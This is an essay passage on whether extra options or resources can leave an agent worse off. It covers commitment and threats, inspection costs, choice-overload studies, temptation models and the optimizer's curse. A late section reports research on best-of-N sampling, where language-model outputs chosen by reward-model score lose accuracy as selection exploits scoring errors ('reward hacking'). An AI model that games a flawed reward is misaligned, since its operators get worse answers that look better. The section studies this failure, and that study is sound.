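An agent can also keep the resource and give up the harmful option. Schelling describes trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock system. A bank with a time lock on its vault keeps its money, but a robber gains nothing by threatening staff who can't open the vault. A secret ballot protects voters from threats because they can't prove how they voted.

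If an agent could always make such commitments freely, visibly and before anyone reacted, having more would never leave it worse off strategically. It could give up unwanted options by commitment, much as free disposal lets it give up unwanted goods. If it committed to act exactly as it would have acted with less, others would treat it as if it had less.

Real commitments often fall short of this. The seller of the house could offer the third party money to cancel the buyer's bet, and threaten to accept $16,000 if he refused. Since the third party would get nothing from the bet if the house sold at that price, he might agree for a modest sum. Schelling also imagines people who bargain by letter and are bound to an offer as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross in the post, they may be bound to incompatible offers and lose a sale that both wanted. A commitment can also come too late,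 since becoming unable to pay a ransom doesn't prevent a kidnapping that has already happened.

Greater ability can make commitment harder. In a game of chicken, a driver who has thrown away her only steering wheel can't swerve, but a skilled mechanic with a workshop in the back of the car might build another, and her rival has to consider that possibility. An agent with many resources may therefore need a stronger commitment than a weaker agent would, although it also has better ways of making one.

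Commitment works best when the rival needs the owner's cooperation, and it helps much less against someone who can take the resource directly. If the oil-producing towns in Colombia had promised not to spend their oil money, armed groups could still have wanted to steal it. The towns would also have had to make the money useless to the thieves or impossible for them to reach.

### Becoming too strong to threaten

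An agent could instead become so powerful that it no longer matters how others react. Suppose the first driver in Chicken has a tank, so going straight is worth 4 to her whether or not the other driver swerves. She will go straight and get 4 without having to throw away her steering wheel, and he will swerve to avoid being crushed. Side effects from rivals are therefore a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which is about a superintelligence with no rivals of similar power, than to a general claim about all agents.

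But being stronger than everyone else does not always let an agent ignore threats. Schelling observes that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the victim. The driver of a new car may get his way by threatening to ram an old one, if the other driver believes him. To ignore such threats, an agent has to be able to protect everything it cares about, and the more it owns around the world, the more it may have to protect.

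The agent also has to become that strong first. As an invented example, suppose a rival must use up 0.8 units of resources to attack, takes everything if it wins, and attacks if its expected winnings exceed what it uses up. Larger holdings give the rival more to win, but they eventually let the agent build better defences.

| Units held | Chance that an attack succeeds | Rival's expected winnings | Does the rival attack? | Units the owner can expect to keep |
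|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | Yes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | No | 5 |

Five units are much better than one, but two are worse than one. An agent that can go from one unit to five before its rival reacts avoids the danger, but an agent that has to collect them one at a time, in full view, may lose everything at two, three or four. If the rival attacks at each of those stages, the agent has a 14% chance of surviving all three, so trying to reach five leaves it with about 0.7 units on average, which is worse than stopping at one.

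## Does having more options cost attention?

More resources usually make more plans feasible, and the agent then has to work out which one to follow. The inclusion proof leaves out this work, but the work can make a longer menu of plans worse than a shorter one only under certain conditions.

### A model of inspection costs

Suppose an agent will take one option from a menu. Each option's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent can learn it only by inspecting the option, which costs 0.01. If the agent inspects n options, the best of them is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so one option gives ½ and three give ¾. After paying for the inspections, the agent can expect

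n/(n + 1) − 0.01n.

This comes to 0.81 for nine options, 0.76 for nineteen and 0 for ninety-nine. Nine is the best number to inspect. A tenth would raise the average value of the best option by 1/110, or about 0.009, which is less than the amount subtracted for inspecting it.

An agent with nine options loses nothing when it receives ninety more, as long as it can inspect nine and ignore the rest. If it has to inspect all ninety-nine, the effort can cancel the whole benefit of choosing. The effort of inspecting options therefore doesn't make a longer menu worse unless ignoring options also takes effort.

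The agent can even gain from the longer menu if it inspects options one at a time. Its best rule is to stop at the first option worth at least 0.86, because another look would then improve its result by less than 0.01 on average. With this rule, it can expect about 0.84 from nine options and 0.86 from ninety-nine, and it will inspect only about seven of the ninety-nine.

In these examples, the new options are as good on average as the old ones, so it doesn't matter which nine the agent inspects. If the ninety new options were all worthless, the agent could skip them as long as they were labeled. If they looked like the others until inspected, nine random inspections would find fewer than one good option on average. The table shows what the agent can expect if it decides in advance how many options to inspect.

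| Menu | Number inspected | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ordinary options | 9 | 0.81 |
| 99 ordinary options, free to stop | 9 | 0.81 |
| 99 ordinary options, must inspect all | 99 | 0 |
| 9 ordinary and 90 worthless options, labelled | 9 | 0.81 |
| 9 ordinary and 90 worthless options, unlabelled | about 28 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the agent loses more than half of what it had. If it could stop as soon as it found an option worth at least 0.5, it could expect about 0.55, still much less than the 0.84 it could get by stopping early with only the nine good options. The agent is free to ignore the bad options, but it first has to find out which they are. The diner with the Hindi menu had the same difficulty, which is one reason Gallow prefers a curated list.

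An agent can avoid this loss if it had the nine options first and can still recognise them, because it can then ignore the ninety new ones. The loss comes from mixing the new options with the old before the agent can tell them apart.

### Two theories of costly thinking

Economists study this problem by asking which menus people want to choose from later. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether someone will eat at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish after the toss, or write down in advance what she would order at each restaurant. If working out her tastes takes effort, she may prefer to wait so she only has to think about one menu. Ergin and Sarver call this aversion to contingent planning.

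To use invented numbers, suppose that at each restaurant the dish she would like better is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. If she guesses, she picks the better dish half the time and gets 5 on average. Thinking about one restaurant's menu always reveals the better dish there, but the effort takes away 3. If she chooses after the toss, she thinks about one menu and gets 7. If she has to plan in advance, she gets 4 by thinking about both menus, 4.5 on average by thinking about one, and 5 on average by guessing, so she does best to guess. She would therefore give up as much as 2 to hear the result of the toss first.

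In Ergin and Sarver's theory, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = max over G of [B(A, G) − c(G)].

Here G is a way of thinking, c(G) is its cost, and B(A, G) is the average value of the option she would pick from A after thinking that way. If more options are added to the menu, she can still think in any way she could before, at the same cost, and the option she picks will be at least as good on average. So V can't fall. This is the inclusion proof again, applied to ways of thinking instead of outcomes.

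Ergin and Sarver argue that someone doesn't need a short menu to avoid analysing a decision too much, because she can choose how much to think and ignore any options she likes. The same holds in a version of the theory where thinking is free but her time for it is limited. They allow that regret or temptation could make her prefer fewer options, but they leave both out of the main model.

The reply depends on c(G) being the same for every menu. That is reasonable if she can see at a glance which dishes are new. But if the new dishes are scattered through the list in a language she can't read, thinking only about the old ones takes more work than before. Monotonicity is also one of the theory's axioms, so the theory can't by itself show that real people satisfy it.

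In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) makes the cost of thinking depend on the menu. He imagines someone choosing a mobile phone provider. The first offers three calling plans, the second offers those and three more, and the third offers all of the second's plans and 34 others. She may prefer the second to the first because she wants some choice, and the second to the third because she dreads comparing forty plans. In his theory, the value of a menu A is what its contents would be worth if thinking took no effort, minus a thinking cost C(A) that is zero for a menu with one option and never negative.

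Suppose the plans follow the inspection model above. The two theories can then disagree about provider C.

| Provider | Plans | Value if she can ignore plans freely | Value if she expects to compare them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 40 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

A shopper who can ignore plans without effort picks C and looks at nine of them, while one who expects to compare them all picks B. Ortoleva notes that his theory allows people to expect to think more than they now consider best, as if tempted to. Such a person may choose a short menu to keep herself from thinking too much.

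It is hard to tell from a single choice whether someone dislikes what is on a menu or dislikes having to think about it. Ortoleva separates the two by imagining a person who must choose in advance from both a shorter and a longer menu, after which a lottery decides which choice she gets. Suppose she is pleased when the chance of getting her choice from the longer menu rises from 50% to 51%. She has to think about both menus either way, so she must prefer what the longer one contains. If she still avoids the longer menu when she can take only one, her dislike of thinking must be the reason.

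Ortoleva divides the effort of choosing from a menu into finding an option the chooser already knows she wants and working out what she wants. *The price of flexibility* (Ortoleva 2013), the published version of his theory, gives conditions under which all the effort is of the second kind. A longer menu isn't always harder to think about. For example, choosing from a wine list would be very easy if one of the options were ten million dollars.

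The theories make different predictions about whether anyone would give up options she could simply ignore. Ortoleva describes a 2006 experiment in which Salgado offered people 50 lotteries and let them swap the whole set for five that a computer would pick at random. They had to decide before seeing the five. When the original set had 50 lotteries, 48% took the swap, compared with 32% when it had 25.

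Anyone who took the swap could instead have kept all 50 lotteries, read any five and ignored the rest. Ergin and Sarver's theory therefore predicts that nobody would strictly prefer the swap, though people who were indifferent might accept it. The rise from 32% to 48% fits Ortoleva's theory better, although just over half still kept all 50. Because the five lotteries were selected at random, the rise is also hard to explain by people taking a short menu as a sign of quality, as they might when a restaurant's expert has chosen a few good wines. Regret doesn't seem to be the reason either, since people behaved much the same whether or not they expected to learn afterwards which lottery had been best.

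### Jams and chocolates

The best-known evidence that people do worse with more options comes from a study Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale Californian grocery store, and gave every customer who came up to it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who visited the smaller one.

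In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 found the choice more enjoyable but also more difficult and frustrating, and they rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 6.3 in the other group. At the end, 48% of the people who had chosen from 6 took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

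Psychologists call this *choice overload*. If it were common, shops could often sell more by stocking fewer products, and monotonicity would fail in everyday life even for people who are free to ignore what they don't want.

Later experiments mostly failed to find such large effects. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 customers in an upscale German supermarket and found almost no difference. Greifeneder found none in the laboratory with exotic chocolates. Both said that small changes in procedure or cultural differences might explain the results, but an effect that disappears so easily can't be very general.

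Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which makes results on different scales comparable. Positive values mean overload, and negative values mean people did better with more options. The jam study had an effect of 0.77. The average over all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

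Published articles reported more overload than unpublished work, by 0.27 on average, and newer experiments found less of it than older ones. Both patterns suggest that surprising early results were more likely to be published. When shops reduced their range, sales sometimes rose, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

### When overload comes back

An average near zero could mean that menu size never matters much, or that larger menus help some people and harm others. The inspection model shows how both effects could occur. Suppose people look at every option, and the effort of inspecting each one, c, varies from person to person. The best number of options for a person is then 1/√c − 1.

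| Cost of inspecting an option | Best number of options | Result with 6 options | Result with 24 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 19 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.62 | 0 |

In an experiment that compared 6 options with 24, people in the top row would do better with 24 and everyone else would do worse. In a mixed group, the gains and losses could cancel out.

In one experiment in the analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, people chose from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger menu made them much less satisfied when the pencils differed in six ways (d = 0.81), but not when they differed in only one (d = −0.12). The pattern was the same for music players, where the effect was 0.54 when people had nine features to compare and −0.28 when they had four. The model predicts this pattern because each option takes more attention to inspect when it has more features.

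Across all the experiments, however, the analysis found that people with expertise or clear preferences benefited from larger menus. Alexander Chernev asked people to choose from 4 or 16 chocolates and measured how firmly they stuck to their choice. Those who had an ideal chocolate in mind were more committed after choosing from 16 (d = −0.36), while those who did not were less committed (d = 0.72).

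These examples are from small experiments, most with fewer than a hundred people. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement between studies came from a few extreme results in both directions. When they removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average was still about zero, but the remaining results differed by little more than chance would produce. So their data support the idea that overload depends on circumstances, but don't reliably show which circumstances are enough to cause it.

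Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, went further with 99 observations from 7,202 people. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The options are complex or hard to compare.
- The decision itself is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People mainly want to minimise effort.

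After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of menu size, contrary to the earlier analysis. The two results can be reconciled, because Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over whatever experiments researchers had happened to run, so their figure depends on how many of those used difficult choices. The conditions are more useful than either average for judging a particular menu.

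Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, use the disagreement between studies as evidence. They start from the idea that satisfaction first rises with the number of options and then falls. If a condition such as time pressure only made this curve steeper or flatter, its peak would stay in the same place. If the condition moved the peak, two experiments with the same menu sizes could find opposite effects, as in the table above. Zhang and Xu prove that a particular pattern of conflicting results is likely only if the curve has a peak and conditions move it, and they report finding this pattern in the published experiments. They conclude that overload exists, and that most researchers missed the curve's shape because they compared only two menu sizes at a time.

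This explains the conflicting results well, but it doesn't show that demands on attention make satisfaction fall. Larger menus may also raise people's expectations or give them more rejected options to regret. An explanation based on attention fits the pencil experiment well because the number of features changed while the number of pencils stayed the same. It is less helpful in explaining why someone would be disappointed with a chocolate after eating it.

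The newer evidence is also mixed. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a large field experiment with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that found choice overload among shoppers. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found the opposite in an online experiment in which more than 2,248 people gave British charities an average of £1.59 out of £2.50 in real money. Offering more charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience, so the researchers describe the usual problem as choice deprivation. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

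For most people choosing among ordinary products, a longer menu seems to do little harm on average and sometimes helps. But the pencils and Salgado's lotteries are both evidence against the stronger claim that more options are never worse.

### Filters, search tools and delegation

A defender of monotonicity could reply that a capable agent would need almost no effort to ignore options. People already sort products by price in online shops, use search engines and ask friends to recommend a restaurant. An agent with more resources could build better tools and use them more often.

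We can test this reply on the menu with nine good options and ninety unlabelled worthless ones. Without a filter, an agent that decides in advance how many options to inspect can expect a payoff of 0.38. A perfect filter that took nothing to build or run would raise this to 0.81, so filtering is worth up to 0.43 per decision. Suppose building the filter reduces the agent's total payoff by 20. That is far too much for a single decision, but spread over a thousand similar decisions it is only 0.02 each. The filter must also process all ninety-nine options every time. If that takes 0.0005 per option, running the filter subtracts about 0.05 per decision, leaving the agent with roughly 0.74.

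The filter therefore recovers most of the loss, but the agent is still slightly worse off than it would be with only the nine good options. This will be true of any filter that uses up some of the payoff, as long as the extra options are worthless. If some of them are valuable, the agent can do better with the longer menu. For example, if the filter could pick out nine options from the upper half of the range, the agent would get 0.86 before subtracting what the filter uses up. It would then prefer the longer menu if the filter used up less than 0.05 per decision.

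Filters also make mistakes, which matter less when the options can replace one another. If the filter wrongly discards three of the nine good options, the agent inspects the other six and still gets 0.80 instead of 0.81. But if a doctor is looking for the only drug that treats a rare disease, and her search tool misses it a third of the time, she loses a third of the value of having it on the list.

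Someone has to look at what a filter rejected to find out how often it makes such mistakes. Inspecting twenty rejected options costs 0.2 in the model, which is a lot for one decision but very little when spread over thousands. Checking whether to trust a filter is therefore easiest to justify when the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, and hardest when the decision is new. Nobody had to check the computer in Salgado's experiment because everyone knew that it chose at random, but it kept the best of the 50 lotteries only one time in ten.

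Delegation moves the work of inspecting options to someone else. It saves attention overall if the delegate can inspect them with less effort, as an experienced wine merchant can, or can use the same work for many clients. Otherwise the agent has to pay for the delegate's time, explain what it wants and check the results. It may also have to worry about what the delegate is trying to achieve.

Choosing a filter or a delegate is also a choice from a menu, which raises an old problem in theories of limited thinking. If making a decision takes effort, so does deciding how much effort to spend on it, and so on without end. Ergin and Sarver answer that their theory describes behaviour, not the thinking behind it. Anyone whose choices satisfy their axioms acts *as if* she had perfectly balanced the effort of thinking against its benefits, so the theory doesn't need to explain how she did it. This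 answer avoids the regress, but it doesn't help an agent that has to build a filter, because the agent's choices would have to satisfy the axioms, and monotonicity is one of them.

Real agents stop the regress with habits and rules of thumb. A shopper might always look at only the first page of results. This takes almost no effort and works well if the results are in a sensible order.

The same trade-off applies to software agents. In a language-model agent, a language model decides what to do and calls other programs, known as tools, to do it. The model's input often includes a description of what each tool does. With 500 tools and 200 words per description, the descriptions would take up 100,000 words of input. A search tool that returned only the five most relevant descriptions would reduce this to 1,000.

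The search tool also improves the agent's choices only if it makes fewer mistakes than the model does when choosing from the full list. If the model would pick the wrong tool from the full list 3% of the time, and the search tool fails to return the right one 4% of the time, adding the search tool saves reading but makes the agent less reliable. If the model picks wrongly 10% of the time because it confuses similar descriptions, the search tool probably helps. If the model never picked the wrong tool from the full list, the list's length would have no disadvantage except the extra reading, which the agent's owner might still want to avoid.

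### Which resources take attention to ignore

How easily an agent can ignore a surplus depends on its form. Money is easy to ignore because its owner can leave it in the bank without considering what she could buy with it. A second warehouse full of steel is also easy to ignore, as are extra computers that an agent can leave switched off. These resources make many more plans feasible, but the agent knows which plans it had before and can keep to them.

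Information is harder to ignore because people often can't judge its value without reading it. A lawyer who needs a hundred documents for a case may receive them separately or scattered among a million others. The larger delivery contains everything in the smaller one and costs almost nothing to store, but she may have to pay for weeks of searching to find what she needs. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that information is free, and reading the files isn't.

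If she had received the hundred documents first, she could have left the rest in their boxes. The order of arrival matters for an agent that gathers resources over time. If it labels new items and keeps them separate, it spends a little effort on each one and can always return to what it had. Putting everything in one pile may save that effort at first, but the agent may lose much more when it needs to find something.

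## Will the agent choose well from a larger menu?

Even if an agent can inspect every option on a long menu without effort, it may do worse than it would with a short one, because an extra option may tempt it or because it may mistake a bad option for a good one. The inclusion proof assumes that neither happens.

### Not knowing what one will want

A longer menu is especially useful to an agent that doesn't yet know its own future tastes. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2017) describes someone who has to choose a drinks menu now and will pick a drink from it months later, when she knows whether the day is windy or sunny. The two kinds of weather are equally likely.

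| Menu | Value if windy | Value if sunny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cocoa | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The menu with both drinks is worth more to her than either drink alone because she doesn't yet know the weather. If she did, the menu would be worth no more to her than the better drink.

The standard theory of such choices comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In it, the value of a menu A is

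V(A) = Σₛ max U(a, s), with each maximum taken over the options a in A.

Each state s is a taste the agent may turn out to have, and U(a, s) is the value of option a under that taste. Applying the inclusion proof to each taste shows that an extra option can't lower the best value under any of them, so it can't lower the sum.

Kreps also worked in the other direction. He assumed monotonicity, which means that an agent never ranks a menu below any part of it. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. He proved that such an agent acts as if it were adding up values under possible future tastes. Ergin and Sarver's theory of costly thinking also assumes monotonicity. Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* later showed that, even without Kreps's second assumption, any agent that satisfies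 monotonicity can be described as uncertain about its tastes, though in some cases extremely pessimistic about them.

Kreps's formula also assumes that the agent is content to let its later self follow whatever taste it has then. But someone who has just given up smoking may expect to want a cigarette next week and hope there won't be one within reach.

### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give each option two numbers. The first, u, is how much the agent values the option when it decides in advance. The second, v, is how tempting the option is at the moment of choice. A menu A is then worth

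W(A) = max (u + v) − max v,

where both maxima are over the options in A. The agent ends up picking the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between its plans and its temptations. The last term is the pull of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not the agent picks it. If the agent picks x, the menu is worth u(x) minus the amount by which the most tempting option is more tempting than x. That amount is the cost of self-control.

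In Dean's example, a dieter has u = 4 and v = 0 for salad, u = 2 and v = 1 for fish, and u = 1 and v = 4 for a burger.

| Menu | What she eats | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Salad, fish and burger | Burger | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When the burger is available, she gives in, so the menu is worth no more to her than a burger alone. When only the fish is added, she resists and eats the same salad as before, but resisting lowers her utility by 1. The fish case is the greater problem for the inclusion proof, because she loses utility even though she makes the right choice. The guests at Thaler's dinner party were in a similar position if only guilt kept them from the nuts.

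The theories differ on how much an agent values two menus combined into one. An agent that knows its taste and feels no temptation values the combined menu exactly as much as the better of the two. Kreps's agent values it at least that much, as with the drinks. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent values it at most that much, but no less than the worse of the two.

### States that count against a longer menu

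An agent may be both unsure of its tastes and afraid of temptation. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, allow for both by letting some states count against a menu. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, write the version with finitely many states as

V(A) = Σᵢ max wᵢ − Σⱼ max vⱼ.

The w's are positive states, in which the agent wants its later self to have good options. The v's are negative states, in which it prefers its later self to have worse ones. Kreps's agent has only positive states, while Gul and Pesendorfer's has one of each, with w equal to u + v.

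A model with several negative states can represent temptations that are harder to resist together than separately. Dekel and colleagues imagine a dieter who wants to eat broccoli and finds it harder to resist cake and potato chips together than either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory rules this out because it implies that combining the broccoli-and-cake menu with the broccoli-and-chips menu cannot produce a menu worse than both. As an invented example, suppose there is one positive state, in which broccoli is worth 4 and each snack is worth 1. There are also two negative states, one in which only cake has value and one in which only chips do, and that value is 1 in each. Broccoli alone is then worth 4, broccoli with one snack 3, and broccoli with both snacks 2.

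The main result for this question is that an agent of this kind satisfies monotonicity exactly when one can describe its ranking of menus without negative states. An agent with only positive states satisfies monotonicity by the same argument as for Kreps.

For the converse, suppose the agent has a negative state. The options in this theory include lotteries, so we can construct a menu of all the lotteries whose value is at or below some ceiling in each state. We choose the ceilings so that each one excludes some lotteries that the others would allow. We then remove only the ceiling for the negative state, which makes the menu larger. The highest value available on the menu rises in the negative state and stays the same in every other state. The formula subtracts that increase, so the agent ranks the larger menu below the smaller one.

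The words "one can describe" are needed because a negative state that gives every option the same value only subtracts a constant from every menu, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The lotteries are needed because, without them, two different sets of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, and a taste that counts for a longer menu in one description may count against it in another. It would then be unclear whether the agent really had a negative state. The original conditions for the formula were slightly too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthened a continuity condition in a 2007 corrigendum.

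One negative state that makes a difference is therefore enough to break monotonicity for some pair of menus, even if the agent prefers the larger menu nearly every time. So evidence that an agent usually values flexibility can't show that more options are *never* worse for it.

### People who lock up their savings

If people have negative states, some should choose to restrict themselves even without a reward. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed an account that locked clients' money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in a few emergencies. It paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so clients who were sure they would handle their money well had nothing to gain from the lock.

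The bank offered the account to 710 clients chosen at random, and 202 of them (28.4%) opened one. Of these, 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. Most also paid a small fee for a locked money box that only the bank could open. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all the clients offered the account than in a control group. The starting balances were small, so this came to 411 pesos, or about $8.

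Women who in an earlier survey had seemed more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones were more likely to open the account, which suggests that they wanted protection from their own later choices. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant. Clients also set a specific savings goal and received a certificate stating it, so some of the extra saving may have come from the goal rather than the lock. The 72% who declined may have felt no temptation, failed to foresee it, or wanted to keep their money within reach.

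Because the lock reduced neither the interest rate nor the balance, some clients may have accepted it out of indifference. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment by Casari that addresses this by charging for commitment. People chose between $100 soon and $110 later, and 65% of them made different choices depending on how far away both payments were. Casari then let these people commit in advance to waiting for the larger payment. When commitment was free, 61.5% took it, compared with 17.9% when it reduced the payment by $2.

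The people who gave up $2 to avoid the extra option are the experiment's clearest evidence against monotonicity, since anyone who was indifferent would have kept the money. But they were only about 12% of all participants. Most participants expected no harm from the extra option, or too little to be worth $2 to avoid.

### When a high score is a bad sign

An agent without temptations can still choose badly if it judges options by a flawed score. Suppose a menu has one good option, which is worth 1 and scores 1. Someone adds k worthless options, each of which independently scores 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option will pick the good one only if none of the others scores 2, so the expected true value of its choice is 0.9^k.

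| Worthless options added | Average true value of the agent's choice | Average score of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.88 |

Examining options uses none of the agent's resources, and the agent follows its rule without error. Judging by the scores, it keeps improving. The 10% error rate also assumes that nobody designs worthless options to score well. If someone did and raised the rate to 50%, ten extra options would leave the agent with about 0.001.

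If all the options come from the same source and a higher score means a higher true value on average, the agent does at least as well on average with more options, however inaccurate the scores are. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because an option with the top score, 2, is always worse than the one that scores 1. With more options, the agent is more likely to find one with this misleading score.

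This problem is easy to confuse with the *optimizer's curse*, a term James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. If an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will usually be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. An option often comes first partly because the agent happened to overestimate it.

In their example, each of three options has an estimate with a standard error of 1. If all three are truly worth 0, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the agent should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives revised figures for options whose true values differ. When the values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the figures are 0.07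 and 98%. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about 2 for thirty options that are all worth 0.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse is an inflated estimate and doesn't mean the agent decides badly. If three options are all worth 0, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm. So the optimizer's curse alone is not a counterexample to monotonicity.

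But it can lead an agent to acquire too much. Suppose the agent pays 0.5 for access to those three options. If it takes the highest estimate at face value, it expects to gain 0.35 on average, but it actually loses 0.5. An agent subject to the curse will tend to overestimate the benefit of a larger menu and of the resources that provide one.

### Picking the best of many AI answers

Language models provide a direct test of choice by a flawed score. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model generates N answers to the same question, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A larger N takes more computing power and makes it more likely that at least one answer is right. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being right, fifty answers will include a right one more than 99% of the time, but the system will return a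 right answer only if the reward model gives it the highest score.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). On all three, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also tested a remedy they call caution, which lowers the score of an answer if it looks unlike the model's typical answers.

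| Test | Peak accuracy, reward model alone | Accuracy at N = 512 | Peak accuracy with caution added | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, the system was right about a tenth as often with 512 answers to choose from as at its peak. Caution removed much of the loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked even better on BigBench-Hard, with 22.1% right at N = 512, so using the reward model's scores there made the choices worse. These results come from one small model and mainly one reward model, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to stronger systems.

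Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how accuracy can rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Suppose the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow bell curves. Right answers have the higher mean, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few samples, the higher mean matters most, so a right answer usually has the top score. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. As n grows, the difference in means stays the same but the effect of the difference in spread increases, until the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer.

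The two curves' highest scores are about equal when n is

exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²].

If the means differ by 1, the formula gives about 23 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A fairly small error in estimating the spread could therefore lead an agent to stop far too early or far too late. The formula is also only a rough guide to the best number of samples.

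Yano and colleagues compared this theory with scores from highly ranked reward models for 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, each with 10,000 answers. Right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. As n increased, accuracy levelled off or fell in some settings but rose steadily in others, so more sampling is not always harmful, even with an imperfect reward model.

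*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows, whatever the relation between score and true quality. The average can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

That seems too general. Suppose answers are good if their scores are in the top 0.1% or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring sample is good is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with fifty and 99% with five thousand. The theorem's conclusion holds if true quality changes direction only once as the score rises. Otherwise, an agent that sees its results getting worse can't be sure they would keep getting worse.

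In all these cases, the system lost accuracy because it used the extra computing power to search for high scores. It could have avoided this loss if it had stopped sampling earlier or ignored the extra answers.

### What an ideal agent would have to know

A larger menu can hurt even an agent that resists temptation and discounts unreliable scores, since the dieter who resists the fish still loses 1. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, an agent satisfies monotonicity only if it has no temptations that conflict with its plans. An agent with such temptations can limit the damage by avoiding menus that would tempt it, but only if it can predict its own behaviour.

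Dean gives an example of how a wrong prediction can make things worse. A diner values salad at 5 and a burger at 1. Salad doesn't tempt her, and she thinks the burger's temptation is 5, but it is really 9. She can sign a contract to pay a fine if she orders the burger, and the fine lowers both the burger's value and its temptation by 2.

Without the contract, she expects to eat the burger, because 1 + 5 is more than 5. With it, she expects the burger's total to fall to −1 + 3 = 2, so that she will eat the salad. She signs, but the burger's real total is −1 + 7 = 6, so she eats it anyway and pays the fine. By her long-run values she ends up with −1, when she would have had 1 without the contract. If she had thought the burger was no temptation at all, she would have seen no reason to sign, but also no reason to avoid restaurants that serve burgers.

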